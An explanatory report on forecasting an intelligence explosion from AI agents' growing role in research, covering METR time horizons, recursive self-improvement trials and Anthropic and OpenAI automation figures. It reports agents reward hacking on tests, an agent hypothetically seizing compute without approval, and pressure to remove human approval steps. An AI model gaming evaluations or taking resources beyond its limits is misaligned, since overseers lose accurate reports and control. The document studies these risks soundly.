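# Forecasting an intelligence explosion from how far AI agents run experiments, money and computing power

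## What is an intelligence explosion, and where do AI agents come into it?

An intelligence explosion is a period of rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI and each gain brings the next one sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good made the argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

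*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an intelligence explosion might fail to follow, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Improvements can get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the process can run short of something AI does not supply, such as chips or data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds energy and human decisions as possible limits.

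To illustrate the first problem, suppose a new model doubles the speed of AI research. If the next improvement of the same size takes three times as much research as the last one, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows even though AI is improving AI. If it needs only one and a half times as much research, it takes three quarters as long. If every later improvement also takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the first takes a year, all the later ones together take three more years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this extreme, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. In reality, physical limits would stop the series before that point.

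Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that work. The effect can be weak, and people can still do much of the work. An intelligence explosion, in the usual sense, is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps speeding up. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also uses the term for a one-off jump to a much faster pace, so two forecasters can expect the same events and still disagree about whether to call them an explosion.

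Technology already feeds back on itself in a weak way. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design the next chips. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the difference with AI is that as it replaces people on more research tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the whole process. Researchers disagree about how far this will go. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, while academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, since only 25 of the 182 researchers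 invited took part, and the interviewers found some of the invitees by searching for papers on this subject.

### What AI progress is made from

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe two ways developers can get a better AI system. One is to use more computing power, either by spending more on chips or because hardware researchers invent better ones. The other is to improve the software, which includes training algorithms, data, fine-tuning and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools.

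Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that training computation has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010 and that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 a year, so effective compute grows more than tenfold each year. These estimates date from early 2025 and are loose. For 2022 to 2024, the plausible range for growth in computation alone was a factor of 1.5 to 11.8 a year.

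Software gets better largely through experiments. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, trains one small model with the change and another without it, compares them and decides what to try next. Research labour covers the thinking, coding and comparing. The two training runs use experiment compute, which is computing power for testing ideas. Money buys both, but chips are scarce, and the same ones could train the company's next flagship model, answer customers or run the AI systems that help with the research. The trade-off between research and customers came up in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries.

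An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as code, a browser or a payment account. It can supply labour by choosing and coding experiments, running them and interpreting the results. It can handle money, such as by paying for data or investing funds to earn more. It can also manage computing power by deciding which experiments get chips and when, or by renting or buying more chips. There is much more public evidence about agents running experiments than about agents handling money or managing computing power.

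Money also links the research lab to the wider economy. In the fuller models that Cunningham and colleagues build, AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more chips and data, which can relieve the shortages that would otherwise stall research. This process depends on sales, investors and construction, so it is likely to be slower than anything that happens inside a lab.

### Three feedback loops

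Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods, and the improved systems then look for further improvements. This loop needs research labour and experiment compute, and it can run on chips that a company already has. Its main delay in early 2025 was training a new leading model, which took about three months, although developers can fine-tune an existing model much faster.

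A software-only intelligence explosion is one that the software loop produces alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson examine this case because it could happen without anyone building a factory. The two main obstacles they see are that fixed chips limit how many experiments can run at once and that each new model takes time to train. They respond that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so both could speed up. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on a growing supply of computing power. If that dependence is strong, a fixed stock of chips would slow the search for better algorithms just when AI had made researchers plentiful.

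In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips by taking over the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. This work needs specialised research labour, physical tests and time in existing factories. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to master it later than software research, partly because experts pass on much of the knowledge through apprenticeship, which leaves little data to train on. Better chips also take longer than better software to have an effect. Factories can start on a new design within weeks, but at the growth rates of early 2025 they would have needed roughly a year to make as many chips as already existed.

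The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots would mine the materials, build the factories and run them, and the extra chips would train AI that designs better robots. The loop needs large amounts of money, raw materials and physical labour, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time needed to go once round a loop its generation time, a term borrowed from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The software loop has the shortest generation time, which is one reason to expect an explosion to start there. A stall in software would not rule out an explosion, though, because the slower loops may still have plenty of room for growth. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could multiply effective compute by about 10<sup>13</sup> before hitting physical limits, better chips by a further 10<sup>6</sup>,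 and more factories on Earth by another 10<sup>5</sup>. These figures are rough because nobody has come near the limits.

### How much an agent decides

An agent can contribute to any of these loops with very little authority or a great deal, so it helps to sort agents by level of control, meaning how much they decide.

At the lowest level the agent advises a person. It might rank ten possible experiments for a researcher, who picks one and starts it. At the middle level the agent acts within a limit that a person set. A researcher might give it 1,000 hours of chip time to use on whatever experiments it thinks best. At the highest level the agent sets the limit itself. It might decide that its project deserves 50,000 hours and take them from another project without a person's approval. With money, the three levels are recommending a purchase, spending from a capped account, and deciding how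 much goes into the account.

How much control an agent has is separate from how skilled it is and how much work it does. An agent could write nearly all of a company's code while people set every budget, and a crude trading program could have sole control of its funds. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mostly described AI taking on a growing share of the work, from tools that speed people up, to agents that handle parts of a project under human direction, to agents that complete whole research cycles. Companies may well give agents more control as they give them more work, but they do not have to.

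Control affects speed because each cycle of the loop takes longer if a person must approve every step. Two days of waiting for approval hardly matter in a three-month cycle, but they take up more than a quarter of a one-week cycle, which makes it more tempting to drop the approval. One academic in the interviews expected companies to try to remove the humans "by all means" once humans were the bottleneck.

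### Faster people and faster progress

Labour uplift is how many times more productive a person is with AI than without it. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster model capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. People often quote one as if it were the other.

An engineer might spend four days writing the code for an experiment and then wait six days for the training run. If AI doubles the engineer's coding speed, the experiment takes eight days instead of ten, which is 1.25 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the training would still take six days, so the experiment would be only about 1.7 times as fast. The engineer could prepare a second experiment while waiting, but that only helps if there are spare chips to run it on.

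The same dilution happens within a researcher's work, because coding is only part of it. In a July analysis of researcher uplift, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula from economics. Research output equals the quantity of code raised to the power β, times the quantity of other work raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time spent coding. If that share is 40% and AI doubles the code while the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 1.3. The formula assumes that extra code is useful even without more of the other work. Where that is false, the gain is smaller.

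Reports of productivity gains can also mislead because people may mean either speed or value. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about the two separately, with value meaning what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Someone who finishes three minor tasks in the time of one works much faster but may add only slightly more value.

Estimates differ on how much AI would have to raise staff productivity, known as uplift, to double the pace of progress. In April 2026 staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that AI made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or something like 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5, and infers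 a figure of about 8 from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All three numbers come from models or judgement. The gap between them matters a great deal because the uplift Anthropic's staff reported is close to fivefold but far from fortyfold.

An estimate of acceleration should also state its cause, because a company can double its pace by buying more chips or hiring more people, with AI adding little. The 1.7-times speed-up that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* counts only the acceleration due to AI. They stress that this is a much bigger deal than employees being 1.7 times as productive.

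### Two milestones

Forecasters often try to date the same two events. One is the arrival of an Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The choice is hypothetical, so no engineer has to lose a job for the definition to be met. The project's earlier *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave a more exact definition, in which the AI, working alone, must match the company's whole human coding staff working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. Without that cap, AI could meet the definition by taking up chips needed for experiments.

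Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects that when AI matches a company's human staff, its engineers will be coding about 20 times faster than they would without AI. AI that can just manage the hardest coding tasks is probably very quick at the rest, and the engineers still at the company can cover what the AI does badly.

Research combines coding with what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the 2025 model, it must be an Automated Coder and also match the top human researcher's taste while using 1% of the company's computing power.

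The two milestones concern different inputs, coding and taste. Once coding is fast and cheap, more of it adds less and less, because experiments that are ready to run have to wait for chips. Better taste gets more out of the same chips, since a well-chosen experiment yields more information than a poorly chosen one for the same computing power. The AI Futures Project therefore expects any software-only explosion to come mainly from improvements in taste. For the same reason, Lifland and colleagues now concentrate on the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher, which they expect in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

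## How much AI research can agents finish on their own in tests?

Coding is the part of AI research that outsiders can test most easily, because a program can check whether code works. Most public evidence therefore comes from coding tasks. Forecasters rely most on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for projecting forward to very capable AI, but Witkin thinks people can learn almost nothing from it about whether AI will soon replace human workers.

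### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a task but to fail at stringing many steps together, so a task's length looked like a good guide to its difficulty.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another eight, the length is four hours (the square root of two times eight), so a single slow worker has less influence than in an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable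 times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

An agent then attempts each task six times, with tools for running code and limits on its time and tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). A program scores the attempts. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

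Next METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that begins near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which it gives 0.8, and this works out as h divided by 4<sup>1/β</sup>. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR's figures for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026: about 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8, so on a task of 35 hours the curve predicts success about 36% of the time.

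A 17-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near the horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The task lengths are for people new to the project, so a task that takes a freelancer two hours might take someone who already knows the code much less time.

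### A doubling every four months

METR first estimated that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. In a January update, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, with the number that take people at least eight hours rising from 14 to 31. On METR's current fit, Metavert puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days), or roughly sevenfold growth a year.

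Metavert took the figures below from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
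| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, and it is the better guide to how much work someone could hand to a model without checking it. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The intervals are so wide that either ranking could be wrong.

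The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, which METR's curve treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at the current pace. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28–47%.

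By contrast, in a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the best models' 50% horizons, the headline figure, by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it could not rule out no change. METR's strongest workers may also have attempted the hardest tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. This would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

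The faster pace also may not last. After the January update, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth even higher, at about tenfold a year, but forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't once it takes up a sizable share of their computing power.

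### Why the tasks are running out

A test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that any time horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. The long tasks also have the least reliable completion times. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these times are more often guessed than measured.

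Longer tasks are expensive to make. If the length of the tasks agents can finish doubles every 129 days, METR would have to double the length of its longest tasks almost three times a year to keep up. To get a decent average time for a month-long task, it must pay several skilled people to work on it for a month each.

Cheating is another problem. METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. According to Metavert, METR could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a usable time horizon in June 2026. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR dropped the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

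Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next attempt in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement than on coding. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

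The test of designing evaluations matters more for an intelligence explosion, because AI researchers do this work every week and a poor evaluation can send months of research in the wrong direction. As with any test of work that a program cannot check, the score depends on people's opinions, and other researchers might have been more lenient than METR's staff.

### Research on a fixed budget

A time horizon doesn't measure what the work costs, and experiments in AI research can cost more than the people who run them. METR therefore proposed a second measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human produce the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice only below that budget.

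The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models started from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 per run for computing power and operating costs.

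GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work at METR's rate would buy a gain of about 4%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so the best agents kept up with human work only on small budgets. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimate. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, though many were not very original.

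The agents in that trial were improving a training method. In September, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, reported what happened when an agent's job was to improve a research agent (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). Their system, AIDE², has two agents in nested loops.

The inner agent does research tasks. For each task, it receives working code and a score to improve, tries changes until it has spent a fixed budget, and submits the code it thinks is best. The budget has to cover both the model's tokens and the cost of running the code. The outer agent reads earlier versions of the inner agent's program and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. The new version does the same tasks on the same budget. If its average grade beats the previous best, the outer agent edits it next.

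The tasks were training machine learning models, solving optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the prompts and surrounding code of other AI systems. The inner agent saw only a public score while it worked and was graded on private data it never saw, so it could not tune its work to that data. Every version had the same budget, so a higher grade had to come from a better way of working.

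In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them raised the best grade, taking it from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs produced two and four successful rewrites.

Selecting agents by their scores can produce agents that are good only at the tasks they were scored on, so Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks. It matched or beat the human-built agent on all of them. Three covered the same broad kinds of work as the original tasks. The agent made some of its largest gains on the fourth, which involved a physics-based weather forecasting model, a field unlike any in the original tasks. On a separate set of tasks, reward hacking also fell from 55% of runs to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

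This is good evidence that an agent can find general improvements to a research agent without human help, but much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. The rewrites changed only the program around the model. The models stayed the same, with Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one. The starting agent was also a stripped-down version of an older Weco product, so some improvements were probably easy to find.

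More importantly, Weco's human-built agent remained the outer agent for the whole run. The agents got better at research tasks, but they did not take over the job of improving agents, the step that could make progress speed up. Srikanth and colleagues tried one of the new agents in that job. It also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it did the job better than the human-built agent, and repeating the experiment often enough to find out would have cost too much. In the main run, the successful rewrites were numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so improvements did not come faster as the agent got better.

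### Choosing what to work on

In both experiments, the agents had a number to improve. Researchers also have to choose projects before they have such a number, and this is a large part of research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this directly by having a model pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

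In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reported a rerun with newer models, two of which scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would typically score within about five points of 50%. A score of 60% is modest evidence of skill, particularly as it was the best of several, and a score slightly below 50% could easily be chance. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to attribute to chance. The labels are opinions that humans match only about three times in four, so a model shouldn't be expected to score close to 100%. Even so, the rerun gives no sign that taste is improving as fast as coding.

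*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence on the other side. In a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn to predict benchmark scores from thousands of past results, while there is no comparable measure of which of two safety proposals is more worth doing.

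### Why success on checkable tasks may not carry over

Agents benefit in two ways when their work is easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE means software engineering. During training, a company can automatically reward a model for each correct answer over a huge number of attempts. Later, when the agent is doing a job, it can write its own tests, use the failures to find and fix bad decisions, and keep working until the code passes.

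The first effect fits what Epoch AI, a research group, found when it looked for faster progress across several benchmarks. Progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

The second effect can greatly lengthen a time horizon. Redwood Research guessed in March that public models already had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. Redwood based the guess partly on its own trials, in which agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large software projects.

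The same set-up did far worse on a hard AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. The agent made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments, struggled to find good ideas and decide which to pursue, and often waited idly for runs to finish. One organisation ran these trials and did not name the tasks, but the weaknesses match those in the NanoGPT trial.

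Some AI research is easy to check. For example, an agent can write a faster version of an experiment from an exact specification and compare its output with that of a slower version known to work. It can also build internal tools or test prompts against a cheap benchmark. Redwood Research argues that most other AI research needs either an expensive run to see whether an idea worked or good judgement to design the experiment and interpret it. An agent can afford to test a thousand bad ideas at a dollar each, but it needs to be right far more often when each test is a million-dollar training run.

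METR's tasks reflect little of this. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. Among other differences, the tasks are scored automatically, few require the agent to use a scarce resource efficiently, and few involve costly mistakes. Scarce chips and costly mistakes are normal in AI research. METR also found that agents' performance drops substantially when the scoring covers the overall quality of the work, not just what an automatic test can check. Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out how researchers come up with ideas and rank them.

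The gap also appears in real work. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark scores would suggest. Part of the difference comes from how people measure task length, because a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the newcomers whom METR times. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times.

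However, agents may not need excellent taste to speed up research. Redwood Research believes much current progress comes from fairly unoriginal work, so agents that engineer very quickly but have ordinary taste could make a large difference while people supplied the ideas. On that view, agents would need only moderately better judgement to run large parts of a project alone, perhaps doing the equivalent of months of human work.

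## How much of the research at AI companies do agents run?

An agent that does well in tests may still get little real work if staff don't trust it, or if the work doesn't come as well-defined tasks. Only the companies can see how much of their research they hand over to agents. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026, but each company measured itself, and they counted different things.

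### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company describes as a prototype.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, and economists use it to track automation. Its tasks are too broad to be much help with AI research, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks of its own, in six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It then rated how far AI had automated each task.

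| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Gives marginal help, such as looking things up or polishing a write-up |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
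| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic had its own models rate the company's work on this scale. The models used Slack messages and other internal documents as evidence, according to Mint's report on the release, *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work reached level 3 or higher, and none reached level 5. The 90% includes the 26% that Claude led, as Campbell (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, although Ghaffary's description of the 90% as work on which Claude collaborates, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, could make the two sound separate. So Claude collaborated on roughly two thirds of the work without leading it, and led about a quarter.

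"Leads" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary use. If an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run is slow, corrects Claude twice and approves the fix, Claude counts as having led the task, even though the engineer decided that the slow run was worth investigating and that the fix was good enough.

The jump from under 1% to 26% also exaggerates how much changed in six months, because the index counts work that crosses a threshold. If Claude went from doing 75% of a typical task to doing 85%, and the rater set the threshold for "most of the task" at 80%, the share of work that Claude led could rise from almost nothing to a large fraction. A forecast that extends the 26% forward as a trend would partly reflect where the threshold was set.

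Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and Anthropic had Claude models rate the work of Claude models. If Claude writes in a Slack thread that it has solved a problem, a Claude rater may accept the claim too readily. Written records also miss some of what people do, such as deciding in conversation to drop a project. Both problems would push the figure up. They matter less for the comparison between February and August, as long as the bias stayed about the same.

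Outsiders can't yet check much of this. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its own staff's. METR has already assessed the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Why the share of code is a poor guide

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% covers lines that Anthropic's records can trace to Claude. People typed less than 20%, because those records have gaps and ordinary software generated some of the other lines. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more,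 which also counts scripts and experimental code.

Chan and colleagues cite company data that put Google's figure at 50% of new code in early 2026. Google is a much larger company with many products besides AI, so this is weak evidence about AI research. Chan and colleagues also cite a 2025 prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away".

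AI's share of code can rise without AI replacing any human work. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all typed by hand, and now merges 800, of which Claude writes 80%, then 160 lines a day still come from elsewhere. The eightfold rise and the 80% share would fit an engineer who types as much as ever and merges 640 lines from Claude on top. They would also fit one who has stopped typing code altogether, as some staff have. One employee told colleagues that they had not written any code for about five months.

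Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but no engineer was going to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of saved labour is misleading. Agents can also write long code where short code would do. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

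To measure whether Claude's code works, Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether each Claude Code session clearly succeeded without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A fault found a week later would probably not count against a session. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

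### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set both dates in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

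Human direction is a large part of that definition. Over the six months before the report, researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

As of mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, the figure that drew the most attention. Until June, total agent running time had been lower than total human working time. OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one workday, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. Running time includes failed attempts and the time that several agents spend on the same problem. As eWeek also notes, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents,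 not how many researchers they could replace.

Use is also uneven among researchers. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as researchers, so the figures cover more than the people who design experiments.

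OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six kinds of work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with marked increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. The amount of output in each category is a fair measure of where agents spend their effort but not of their influence, because a one-sentence decision can cancel a project that has thousands of lines of code.

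The best evidence in OpenAI's report may be how often researchers ask colleagues for help, which can be measured without ratings. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for getting technical help from other teams, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the traffic. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers seem to be taking those questions to agents because the answers are good enough. The number of experiments per active experimenter was also higher in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had far more computing power by then, which would have raised the number even without agents.

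### Agents as alignment researchers

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In two studies at Anthropic, researchers gave agents this work from the first hypothesis to the final result, so the studies are more informative about research than any count of code or hours.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. If the two people worked normal weeks, the agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring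 rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

The larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick.

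For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents repeated this cycle many times and could read each other's findings.

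The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If training raised a model's honesty from 60% of cases to 80%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best method for each of the ten behaviours also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

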